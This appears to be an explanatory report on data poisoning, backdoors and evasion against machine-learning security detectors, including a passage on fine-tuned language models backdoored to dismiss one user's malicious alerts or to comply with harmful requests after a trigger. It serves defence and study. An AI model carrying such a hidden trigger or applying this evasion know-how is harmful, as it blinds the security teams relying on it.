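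When an attacker controls all the incoming data, a detector that keeps every point it has accepted is harder to poison than one that replaces old points. Each new point counts for less as the data accumulates, so the number of malicious points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker moves the detector's centre. If the detector keeps a fixed number of points, the number needed grows only in proportion to that distance. With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by five radii takes at least 147,000 malicious points if the detector keeps all its data, but 5,000 if it replaces old points. Keeping all the data would be a good defence if networks never changed, but it also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to new software.

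Kloft and Laskov also used recorded web traffic to test an attacker with full control. They trained the detector on 250 ordinary requests and attacked it with one example from each of 20 classes of exploit. To get an exploit accepted, the attacker had to replace between 0 and 35 per cent of the original number of training points, or at most about 88 requests.

These results assume an attacker who knows the trained model at every step. An intruder on a laptop knows much less, so the bounds are pessimistic in that respect. The results also assume that benign traffic stays the same on average. If it drifts in the direction the attacker wants, the centre can move further than the formula's limit.

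### Who supplies the data behind a baseline

The influence of an intruder with one laptop depends on their share of the baseline that judges their activity, rather than their share of all the organisation's data. The laptop's beacon makes 288 connections a day. Suppose each of the organisation's 1,000 laptops, including the intruder's, also makes 432 legitimate connections a day. In the formula, *v*/(1 − *v*) is the number of malicious records divided by the number of benign ones.

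| Baseline kept for | Legitimate connections a day | Intruder's share | Where the mean settles if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder's server | 0 | 100% | No limit |
| The infected laptop | 432 | 40% | 2 |
| A department of 20 laptops | 8,640 | 3.2% | 0.1 |
| All 1,000 laptops | 432,000 | 0.07% | 0.002 |

A baseline for each destination is the easiest to poison. If only compromised machines contact the intruder's server, the intruder supplies all of its traffic history and has no earlier average to shift. A detector should treat such a server as having no baseline, even if its traffic is consistent.

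A fleet-wide baseline is hard to poison but poor for spotting what is unusual for one machine. The range of normal values across 1,000 laptops covers developers who download software all day as well as receptionists who mostly use email. A beacon on a receptionist's laptop may therefore fall inside that range without any poisoning. A SOC can reduce this problem by also keeping a baseline for each machine and letting the filter close an alert only if the activity looks normal on both, but this leaves more harmless alerts open, especially for people with unusual jobs.

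A shared baseline also has to limit each contributor's influence. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a system in which many machines build local models of which programs start which others, and a central system merges them. One machine can lower the alert thresholds for everyone by adding rare, unrelated events to its own model. F-Secure considers defences that discard suspicious local models before the merge. Without such a check, or a cap on each machine's weight, an intruder who controls a small share of the machines could have a disproportionate influence on the baseline.

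### Safeguards and their costs when the network changes

A safeguard that slows an intruder usually also slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes in the network. Suppose a new backup program moves the laptop's ordinary values from 0 to 4 overnight. The new values are outside the accepted range of 3, so the simple detector raises an alert for each one and doesn't learn from them. An analyst has to approve them before the detector can adapt. An intruder who shifts the values in small steps triggers no alerts and needs no approval.

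**Robust estimators.** If the detector uses a median instead of a mean, an intruder who controls 40 per cent of the data has no effect in the simple model, because the benign majority keeps the median at 0. However, a median also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes, such as the backup program. With a four-week window of training data, a mean would move far enough to stop the false alerts about a week after the analyst's approval, when a quarter of the window contained the new values. A median would take two weeks, because the new values would have to fill half the window.

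**Delayed use of new data and labels.** A SOC can wait, say, four weeks before training on new records. If analysts discover the intrusion in that time, they can delete its records or correct its labels before the model learns from them. But the backup program would cause four more weeks of false alerts unless somebody made an exception. Delay also doesn't help if the C2 channel stays hidden for longer than the waiting period, as the intruder intends.

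A more selective approach is to keep doubtful activity out of the training data while it remains doubtful. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion detector that learns continuously and carries suspicious states forward to avoid learning malicious behaviour as normal. This presumably works best when the activity looked suspicious from the start.

**Limits on change per retraining.** If the mean can move by at most 0.1 a week, an intruder needs at least 20 weeks to raise it to 2. The same limit makes the false alerts about the backup program last ten weeks, because the mean has to reach 1 before the detector accepts a value of 4. A weekly limit only delays the intruder, because 20 acceptable steps can add up to a shift that nobody would have approved at once. The SOC should therefore also measure the total change since the last model that people checked thoroughly.

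Software that detects drift, a gradual change in the data, does not reliably identify poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoned detectors for networks of connected devices, such as cameras and sensors. None of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned record when the attack changed labels, and they did so only occasionally when it added noise to the data. In one noise test with a poisoning rate of 40 per cent, one of 24 alarms fell on a poisoned record. Counting only alarms that coincide with a poisoned record is a strict criterion, because accumulated damage could trigger an alarm later. Even so, the absence of drift alarms is poor evidence that the training data are clean.

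A rise in false alarms may be a better warning. In one version of Kloft and Laskov's model, the detector reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning if its false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can move the mean in the illustration to at most 0.19 on average, compared with 0.16 when no benign data are rejected. The rule prevents the runaway movement that begins when the detector rejects benign values. However, the backup program would also trigger the rule and stop the detector from learning just when its model was out of date. A SOC that uses this rule has to count false alarms before its filter closes them, or it may miss the rise.

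The accepted range needs protection as well as the mean. In the 2012 version of their analysis, Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed because attackers could also poison a radius that the detector learned. They note that operators usually set it by hand after inspecting alarms. Adjusting it this way takes staff time whenever legitimate traffic becomes more varied.

The SOC can keep a fixed set of recorded attacks out of the training data and test each retrained model on it before putting the model into service. This is particularly useful against slow poisoning because it can reveal a decline that builds up over many retrainings. If the first model caught 95 of 100 recorded beacons and the latest catches 80, there is a problem even if no single retraining lost more than one or two.

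Such a test can also screen individual training examples. Huang and colleagues describe a spam-filter defence that trains the filter with and without a candidate message, then compares the two versions on messages with known labels. In an experiment, it rejected every message from an attack designed to make the filter block legitimate email. The filter then classified 95 per cent of legitimate messages correctly, down from 98 per cent, and 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent. But the attack messages did obvious damage, and a record that does almost none by itself might pass the test. Hershkovitz (2026) writes more generally in *Data Poisoning Primer* that screening tools struggle when poisoned samples look valid.

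The reference set must also cover the route or machine the intruder is using. The attack on the PCA detector targeted one route, so recorded floods on other routes might still have set off alerts even after the poisoning. If each machine has its own baseline, the SOC would need to replay the recorded beacons against every baseline.

A model may also fail this test because of a legitimate change. If the backup program resembles an old attack, a model that has correctly learned to ignore the program may fail, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the loss in detection. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studies when a retrained intrusion detector should replace the one in service. It argues that several earlier systems for handling drift either reject individual predictions or adapt continuously, without deciding whether a specific new model should be put into service.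 In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) use a related comparison, against a distilled model (a simpler imitation of the original), to help look for flaws that appear only with a trigger.

**Rollback.** If the SOC discovers an intrusion, it can restore a model from before the intruder arrived. It then has to retrain without the intruder's records, or the next update will poison the model again. To do this, the SOC needs dated copies of the model and a record of the data used to train each one. Restoring an old model also removes the legitimate changes the detector has learned since, so the false alerts about the backup program return. The SOC may not know when the intrusion began, and restoring an even older model to be safe discards more of what the detector has learned.

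Some newer detectors keep a replay buffer outside the model, which also needs cleaning. It stores old examples that the detectors train on again at each update to retain what they learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corrupted entry in this buffer can affect every later update. Restoring only the model would leave that entry in place.

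## Hidden triggers and bias in trained triage models

A slowly poisoned detector gets worse at catching recorded attacks, so a SOC that replays them after each retraining may notice the decline. A backdoored model is harder to catch because it detects recorded attacks about as well as before and fails only when the attacker's trigger is present. Researchers have planted a backdoor in a network traffic classifier using only correctly labelled data. A smaller experiment made two language models dismiss malicious alerts about one user, but did not establish whether they would also dismiss such alerts about other users.

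### A backdoor made from correctly labelled traffic

An attacker can plant a clean-label backdoor without access to the labels by adding the trigger to harmless activity, which the defender then correctly labels benign. Suppose the malware on the laptop occasionally makes a short burst of unusual connections and does nothing else. The SOC labels that traffic benign, and the model learns to associate the burst with benign activity. Months later, the malware makes the same burst alongside its C2 connections, and the model classifies them as benign too.

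*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of attack on recordings of the Neris botnet, a group of infected machines on a university network. The recordings contain about 9 million connections. Each training record summarised one machine's connections to one destination port over 30 seconds, with counts of connections and totals for packets, bytes and duration. The researchers attacked two classifiers, one built, like AACT, from gradient-boosted trees and the other a small neural network.

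The simulated attacker estimated which features most influenced the verdict, then searched malicious traffic for a run of connections that gave those features values typical of an attack. Adding this run to benign traffic produced benign records with an unusual combination of suspicious values. The classifier apparently learned to treat that combination as an exception. The attacker could add connections but not remove them or change labels.

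The attackers needed to know which features the classifier used and to have a small sample of similar labelled traffic, but they didn't need to see the classifier's verdicts. Ranking the features with a decision tree trained on their own sample worked at least as well, on average, as querying the classifier. Keeping a SOC's verdicts secret therefore gives little protection against this attack, although it hinders evasion by repeated queries.

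With 0.1 per cent of the training records poisoned, the tree-based classifier labelled up to 70 per cent of the malicious test records carrying the trigger as benign. With 1 per cent poisoned, the figure reached 95 per cent. An unpoisoned model had classified all of these test records correctly. The neural network was generally more resistant, especially when a second network compressed the raw connections into features for it. In that version, the attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and 63 per cent of the time with 10 per cent poisoned.

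A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent requires little traffic. It would be about 143 records, based on later experiments on the same recordings, where 0.5 per cent came to 714. One machine can produce 143 of these 30-second records in about 70 minutes.

Poisoning an alert filter would be harder than poisoning a classifier that judges traffic directly, because the filter learns only from activity that raised an alert. To poison 0.1 per cent of 100,000 past alerts, an intruder would have to raise 100 alerts containing the trigger, risking discovery each time, and have analysts close them all. The success rates above come from a classifier that judges traffic directly, so they may overstate what an intruder could achieve against a filter.

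### Why test accuracy stays high

An accuracy test compares the model's verdicts with known labels on records it did not see in training. If none of these records contains the trigger, the backdoor has little effect on the score. Severi and colleagues found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by less than 0.037 on average, from starting values of 0.96 for the trees and 0.93 for the neural network.

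Testing on a portion of the poisoned data also fails to reveal the backdoor. The poisoned records are labeled benign, so a backdoored model that classifies them as benign passes the test. To expose the backdoor, a tester needs *malicious* records that contain the trigger, and only the attacker has those before the attack.

The poisoned records are also hard to detect. Severi and colleagues tried to find them with Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual records, and its F1 score was between 0.012 and 0.019, where 1 is perfect.

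### Fine-tuning a language model to dismiss one user's alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a security team that triages alerts with an open-weight language model on its own servers. The team switches to a fine-tuned version, a copy that somebody has trained further for a specific task, because it scores higher on a security benchmark. However, whoever fine-tuned the model also trained it to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice.

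To test the idea, the researchers wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each consisted of a user's name and a short text about a suspicious process. They then added 100 malicious alerts about Alice with the label "benign" and kept another 100 for testing. Because the added labels are false, this is not a clean-label attack. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on the mixture and compared them with the untuned models and with versions fine-tuned on the clean alerts alone.

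| Version | Llama: accuracy on validation alerts | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: accuracy on validation alerts | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean alerts | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result "a perfect, reliable backdoor", but their figures don't show that the flaw is specific to Alice. A model that labelled every alert benign would also dismiss all of hers. If the validation alerts had the same mix as the original 1,000, that model would score 85 per cent, which is higher than either poisoned model scored. The poisoned models may have learned something about Alice, or mostly learned to label alerts benign. Testing the same malicious alerts under other names would have shown which, but the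 paper gives no such result.

The version of Qwen fine-tuned on clean alerts already dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison can account for only the remaining 29 percentage points. The clean version's accuracy of 86 per cent is barely better than always answering "benign". Training data with so few malicious examples probably taught it to dismiss alerts without an attacker's help. A training reward that favours closing alerts might do the same. Llama is better evidence of the poison's effect, since its dismissals rose from 20 to 100 per cent.

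The experiment showed that about 100 mislabelled examples in a training set of roughly a thousand can turn a model that catches most malicious alerts about a user into one that catches none. The paper is exploratory and only five pages long, and Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that real alerts are far more complex and varied. They did not test how few examples would be enough. They also did not show that an attacker could publish a poisoned model that outperforms honest alternatives, since both of their poisoned models scored worse than the clean versions. A SOC that measured accuracy separately on malicious alerts might well have rejected them.

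They recommend considering the provider's reputation, being more cautious about fine-tuned models, and assessing the risks before a model makes automated decisions. The advice is sensible, but they did not measure how much any of it would help.

### How many examples are enough

In the experiment with Alice, about 9 per cent of the alerts were poisoned, a share that few outsiders could reach in a large data set. For language models, though, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every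 model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same size of Llama model that Karlsen and Eilertsen used. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

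This probably applies to language models fine-tuned for triage too, at least in that a SOC should not expect a large alert history to dilute the poisoned examples. The figure of 250 does not carry over, because Souly and colleagues did not test triage and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Their attacker also wrote both the request and the model's answer. The equivalent in a SOC would be writing both the alert and the analyst's verdict, so an intruder who can only generate alerts has less control.

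There is less reason to apply the finding to filters built from decision trees. Severi and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on a training set of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned records rose together, and their results can't show which one matters.

### Access, selectivity and retraining

An intruder who controls a laptop could attempt the clean-label backdoor if the SOC trains on that laptop's traffic. The attack on the language model requires control of the labels or the training itself, so it suits a dishonest model supplier or someone who has broken into the SOC's case records. There is good evidence that the flaw affects only inputs containing the trigger in the traffic classifier, which kept nearly all its accuracy on clean data, but the evidence for the language models is weak.

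Neither experiment included the routine retraining a model would get in a SOC. If the SOC trains a new classifier each month on the past six months of records, the backdoor should last as long as enough poisoned records remain in that window.

A poisoned language model carries the flaw in its weights, and further training on clean data may not remove it. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later safety training as inconclusive.

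Removing a backdoor from a small neural network can also take a lot of verified data. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called Selective Amnesia on a backdoored traffic classifier. The method first trains the network on wrong labels to erase both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on clean data. With clean data equal to 5 per cent of the training set, the attack's success rate fell from about 65 to 30 per cent. Even 10 per cent did not remove the backdoor completely. Five per cent of this training set is about 7,100 records, which would take an analyst almost 120 hours to verify at one minute each.

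### Isolating poisoned records before training

The same paper proposes removing the poison before training, without a verified clean set. The defence takes advantage of two constraints on the attacker. A clean-label attacker can only poison records that end up with a benign label, and an effective trigger has to use features that strongly influence the verdict. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a decision tree to rank the features and keep only the most influential. For the botnet data, this reduced about 1,100 features to four.
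2. Group the benign-labelled records into clusters with similar values on those features. Poisoned records share the trigger's values, so most of them should fall into a few small clusters.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a temporary model on it together with all the malicious records.
4. Measure the model's loss, a number that is high when its predictions are badly wrong, on each remaining cluster. A poisoned cluster should have a high loss, because its records look suspicious but carry benign labels. Add the 5 per cent of clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, retrain, and repeat until the set contains 80 per cent of the clusters.
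5. Treat the rest as suspicious. Either remove them or "patch" them, replacing the values of their most influential features with values drawn from the clean set.

For the tree-based classifier, this worked well against the basic version of the attack:

| Training records poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after removal | Attack success after patching | F1 after removal | F1 after patching |
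|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Removing suspicious clusters lowered the F1 score on normal data by as much as ten percentage points, from about 96 per cent for an unpoisoned classifier. It removes rare but legitimate activity along with the poison. Patching keeps more of that activity, but in most cases attacks still succeeded around 10 per cent of the time.

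The neural network performed much worse. Severi, Boboila and colleagues report in a later, shorter version of the paper that the network's F1 score after removal was between 46 and 65 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the unpoisoned network in 2023. Few SOCs would accept that loss to prevent an attack they may never face.

The defence also worked poorly against a stealthier trigger that imitates the statistics of normal traffic, leaving between 31 and 65 per cent of those poisoned records in the supposedly clean set. Severi and colleagues say that this attack still had limited success because its design favours stealth. That is hard to reconcile with their 2023 experiments, where this trigger succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against the tree-based classifier once 0.5 per cent of the data was poisoned.

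Severi and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of malicious Windows files. Removal left attack success at 6 to 21 per cent. Patching sometimes increased attack success, in one case from 59 to 68 per cent.

Even so, the clustering method did far better than older defences designed for image recognition. One of these, Spectral Signatures, removed 1,000 records from a training set in which 0.5 per cent were poisoned, and an average of 4.8 of the removed records were poisoned. Random removal would have caught about five. An attacker who knows about the clustering defence could try to evade it by including less influential features in the trigger, though this would probably make the backdoor less reliable.

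### Where the data and the model come from

A SOC can only cluster training data it has. If it downloads a finished model, as in the scenario with Alice, it usually has the weights but not the training examples, so it has to rely on the supplier and on its own tests.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on this problem with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends recording where data came from and who has changed them in a signed ledger that allows additions but no silent edits. It also advises organisations to compare cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered a data set, and to have anyone who revises the data sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the data.

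For models trained elsewhere, the guidance advises asking suppliers to certify that their data contained no known compromised material. It also advises validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. In a SOC, that feedback would include analysts' verdicts on alerts.

These controls would stop someone from altering labels in the case records unnoticed or swapping the model file during delivery, but they would not stop either of the attacks described here. The laptop's poisoned traffic is a genuine recording from a known machine, so it would pass a provenance check. A dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. Provenance records are more useful after the SOC discovers an attack, when it needs to find every record from the infected laptop and every model trained on those records.

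Some of the guidance on poisoning seems optimistic given the experimental results. It recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training, but Isolation Forest found almost none of the poison in the botnet data. It also suggests adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones if there are few of them, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The guidance also treats gradual change as a sign of natural drift and abrupt change as a sign of attack, which a patient attacker can exploit by making changes gradually.

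### Testing for a trigger nobody has seen

A SOC should also replay known attacks against models from outside suppliers, using alerts the supplier has never had access to. It should compare the new model's verdicts with the previous model's for each type of attack, because a model that is better on average can still dismiss alerts for an attack type that the old one escalated.

The SOC can also test whether the model's verdict changes with details that shouldn't affect it. It could take 100 known malicious alerts and submit each one under every user's name. With 1,000 users, that makes 100,000 verdicts, which is feasible for a small model. A backdoor tied to Alice's name would then show up because the model would dismiss every malicious alert submitted under her name.

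This works because the tester guessed that the trigger was a user name. The trigger in the traffic classifier combined eight features, and if each had just ten possible ranges, there would be 100 million combinations to try. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester who nearly found it might see nothing wrong.

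The attacker, however, has to use the trigger eventually. A SOC can prepare for this by keeping an older model running alongside the new one and sending an analyst any alert that only the new model would close. The NSA guidance similarly recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them. But the models must be trained on different data. The botnet attack worked on both decision trees and a neural network, so two types of model trained on the same poisoned records could share a backdoor.

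The second model also has to be reasonably good at triage. The untuned versions of Llama and Qwen would have been useless as the second model, because they seem to have labeled nearly every alert malicious and would have sent almost every closure back to an analyst.

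## Command-and-control traffic made to look ordinary

An intruder who cannot influence a model's training can still change the traffic that the model classifies. Researchers have made C2 traffic pass as harmless in several tests, and the intruders behind the SolarWinds compromise disguised theirs in a real campaign. The tests targeted detectors and blocking systems rather than false-positive filters. They show how much a disguise can change a model's classification, but not how often a SOC would miss an attack.

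### The Palo Alto Networks test

The security company Palo Alto Networks tested an attack on a deep-learning detector for C2 in unencrypted web traffic, and the test is listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the company's researchers built a model from a published design and trained it on data similar to their production model's. It performed similarly to the production model. They then altered malicious samples and queried the model they had built repeatedly until it misclassified them.

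According to the earliest version of the record, keithmanville's *added palo alto case-studies* (2020), the team trained the model on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers, and it caught about 99 per cent of malicious traffic while wrongly flagging about 0.01 per cent of harmless traffic. If 100 connections in a million were malicious, it would raise 99 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, which is very good for this field.

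The team then removed parts of the header that C2 traffic does not normally need. The model had classified a header from known C2 traffic as malicious with more than 99 per cent confidence, but it classified the altered headers as benign with more than 80 per cent confidence. The record gives no evasion rate, so the result shows that an attacker could make the detector fail, but not how reliably.

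It is also unclear which model the team evaded. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* reproduces a later version of the record, which calls the team's model a proxy, or stand-in, for the target. The record then says the team evaded "the ML-based spyware detection model", which could be the proxy or the company's live product. If it was the product, a disguise developed against the proxy also worked against the product. Either way, the team had a large advantage over an outsider, who would have to collect comparable training data.

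A disguise that gets traffic past a detector may not be enough to make a filter close an alert. If the model's two confidence figures add up to 100 per cent, it still gave the altered headers up to a 20 per cent probability of being malicious. A filter that weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm would close alerts only below 9 per cent, so an alert at 15 per cent would stay open.

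The same team also tested a public detector for machine-generated domain names, which some malware uses to find its controller. According to keithmanville, the detector recognised more than 70 per cent of the names from 16 malware families, but less than 25 per cent after the team inserted one string into each name. The choice of defence depends partly on whether a disguise adds something, as this one did, or removes something, as the web-traffic disguise did.

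### Malware that imitated a chat service

In *Bringing a GAN to a Knife-Fight*, Rigaki and Garcia (2018) tested working malware on a real network. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 217 connections recorded while two people used Facebook chat. A GAN is a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitations and the other tries to tell them from real examples. The malware then adjusted the size, duration and spacing of its own connections to match the GAN's output.

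A router running an intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic as well as detecting it, let through only traffic that resembled the chat service's. After enough training of the GAN, the router no longer blocked any of the malware's traffic, but it approved that traffic in only about 63 per cent of its decisions. In the rest, it had too few connections to classify the traffic and let it pass by default.

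The tables in the paper suggest that this default accounted for the last part of the improvement:

| GAN training rounds | Blocked | Approved as chat | Too few connections to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 100 | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| 400 | 0% | 63% | 37% |

Between 100 and 400 rounds, the approval rate did not rise, but blocking fell because the malware more often sent too little traffic to judge. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the router's default decision clearly helped the malware.

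The disguise also slowed the malware down. Rigaki and Garcia report that it normally made 15 to 20 connections a minute, but averaged somewhat more than one a minute with the best imitations. They considered that fast enough for C2. The router did not check whether the traffic went to Facebook, and Rigaki and Garcia acknowledged that the imitation was not yet meant to convince a person.

### From altered features to working packets

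*NetGuise* (2026) describes some classifiers of encrypted traffic that must classify a connection after seeing only its start. To evade them, disguised traffic has to look ordinary from the first packets. According to the paper, the resistance of these early classifiers has not been tested enough under realistic conditions.

Newer research also sets a stricter standard for a successful attack. Many earlier attacks changed the numbers a classifier receives without producing packets that would result in those numbers. Such an attack can look successful even if no network could carry it.

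Suppose a connection contains ten packets and 5,000 bytes, so its average packet size is 500 bytes. An attack that only edits these numbers could lower the average to 200 bytes and leave the other two unchanged, but no real connection could have all three values. To reach that average with the same amount of data, the malware would have to send 25 packets. This changes the packet count and probably the timing, either of which might look suspicious.

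The altered traffic also has to follow the rules of its protocol. *NetGuise* points out that a connection may be impossible if the changes break the opening exchange that sets up encryption. A program can pad or delay a message, but it cannot make the message smaller than its contents or send it before the contents exist. The altered traffic must also still deliver the intruder's orders.

Whether the attacker knows the detector's verdict also matters. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) concerns an attacker who gets the verdict but not the score behind it. The malware in the chat experiment could also learn only the verdict, by testing whether the router had cut off its internet connection, but a SOC's filter gives an intruder no such signal.

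Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated attackers who added pieces of harmless apps to Android malware. Attackers who saw only the detector's verdict, and added pieces at random until it changed, evaded ordinary detectors 62 per cent of the time on average. Attackers with full knowledge of the model succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Network traffic is harder to alter freely than an app, so the rates for C2 are probably lower.

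### What slow traffic can afford

These constraints matter less to an intruder who is in no hurry. A day's orders may fit into a kilobyte, and padding them to a hundred times that size still adds only 100 kilobytes to the laptop's traffic. Delays of several hours don't matter if the intruder plans to stay for months. The malware in the chat experiment gave up more than nine-tenths of its connections and still received orders.

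Slow traffic also produces fewer alerts, and may produce none. A SOC can counter this by judging connections over weeks rather than minutes. A beacon that calls once a day leaves one record in a daily analysis but 30 in a monthly one. Analyzing longer periods requires more storage and gives the intruder more time before the SOC has enough data to judge.

Going slowly helps an intruder less when stealing data. At one megabyte a day, copying ten gigabytes would take about 27 years, so the intruder must eventually send more, steal less or use another route. The constraints therefore protect a SOC better against bulk theft than against an intruder who waits for an occasional command.

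### SUNBURST

Skilled intruders do disguise C2 as routine traffic, as they did with the SUNBURST malware. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (December 2020) describes how the intruders hid SUNBURST in updates to Orion, a product of the software company SolarWinds. The updates carried valid digital signatures from March to May 2020. FireEye later attributed the activity to a group called APT29.

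Once installed, SUNBURST stayed dormant for up to two weeks before it retrieved commands. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, FireEye's follow-up, explains that the malware's traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program protocol, which the genuine software used to send telemetry (routine reports) to its maker. The malware also stored its data in the configuration files of a legitimate Orion component. An analyst who investigated the connection would have found a signed program from a known supplier that appeared to be working normally.

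This is evidence of C2 imitation in practice, but FireEye's description does not show that the disguise fooled a learned filter. The intruders also had a much better starting point than the intruder on the laptop, because their malware was part of the software it imitated. But the malware's servers did not belong to SolarWinds, so the destination was still a possible clue.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

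A filter is harder to evade if it relies on evidence that is hard for an intruder to change. The header parts that the Palo Alto Networks team removed were easy to drop because the malware did not need them. Changing which program opens the connection is harder. If host logs show that an email attachment started the laptop's beacon, disguising the beacon's traffic as the updater's does not change that record. The intruder would have to take over the updater itself or tamper with the logs, and tampering would not affect copies that the laptop had already sent to another machine.

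Identity logs, which record who signed in to what, add evidence about what the intruder does with the orders. Suppose the laptop's owner works in reception, and soon after one of the beacon's connections the same account opens the finance department's file server for the first time. That sign-in is unusual even if the beacon's timing is ordinary. A filter that judges each alert separately would miss the link between the connection and the sign-in. This evidence appears only once the intruder acts, so it may come late.

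A popular destination is weak evidence that a connection is harmless, because intruders can send commands through widely used services. Rigaki and Garcia give Gmail and Google Docs as examples from before 2018.

Palo Alto Networks describes a case where command-and-control traffic imitated legitimate software and used valid domains, but still left anomalies that other security controls could detect. The company sells products that combine network and host evidence, so the case is an illustration rather than an independent test.

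Another approach is adversarial training, which adds disguised examples to the training data with their correct labels. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, claims that a detector trained this way will effectively counter evasion by one C2 framework. For Windows malware, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) found that about 95 per cent of attacks failed after adversarial training, with no loss of detection performance. However, the training covers only disguises similar to the examples.

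### Classifiers that ignore harmless-looking additions

A monotonic classifier offers a guarantee instead. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the formal condition. If *x* and *x′* are two sets of feature values, and no value in *x′* is lower than the corresponding value in *x*, then

f(*x*) ≤ f(*x′*)

where f is the maliciousness score. Raising a feature can therefore raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If every change available to an attacker only raises features, the attacker cannot turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

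Suppose a filter keeps an alert open if it scores at least 4. The filter adds 3 points for regular connections and 2 for a server that no other department contacts. An ordinary version also subtracts 2 points if the program contacts well-known services, but the monotonic version ignores those contacts. Suppose also that specialist software in one department raises 140 alerts a day and the intruder's beacon raises ten.

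| Source of the alerts | Alerts a day | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updater | 850 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Specialist software | 140 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Beacon without disguise | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The same beacon with harmless contacts added | 10 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |

The ordinary filter closes all ten alerts about the disguised beacon. The monotonic filter leaves them open, but it also leaves the specialist software's 140 alerts open. At ten minutes each, these false positives would take analysts more than 23 hours a day. Raising the threshold to 6 would make the filter close the false positives, but it would also close the beacon's alerts, even if the beacon were not disguised.

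The filter could recover much of this loss by counting signs of harmlessness that the intruder cannot easily add. For example, it could subtract 2 points only if the IT department had approved the program and its file had not changed since. The specialist software would drop to 3 and the beacon would stay at 5. SUNBURST would defeat this rule because it arrived inside an approved product.

### The cost and limits of monotonicity

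In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested a monotonic classifier on more than a million programs. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the classifier detected 62 per cent of malware, a rate about 13 per cent lower than an ordinary classifier's. Because the false-positive rate was fixed, the weaker performance showed up as missed malware instead of extra alerts.

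The guarantee also depends on the features. Gimenez and colleagues compared a standard set of several thousand features with a set of 40 chosen because attackers would struggle to change or reduce them. For each combination of model and features, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs. They measured detection by AUC, which is 50 per cent for random guessing and 100 per cent for perfect separation of malicious and harmless files.

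| Model | 40 chosen features: AUC | 40 chosen features: malware that resisted all attacks | Standard features: AUC | Standard features: malware that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
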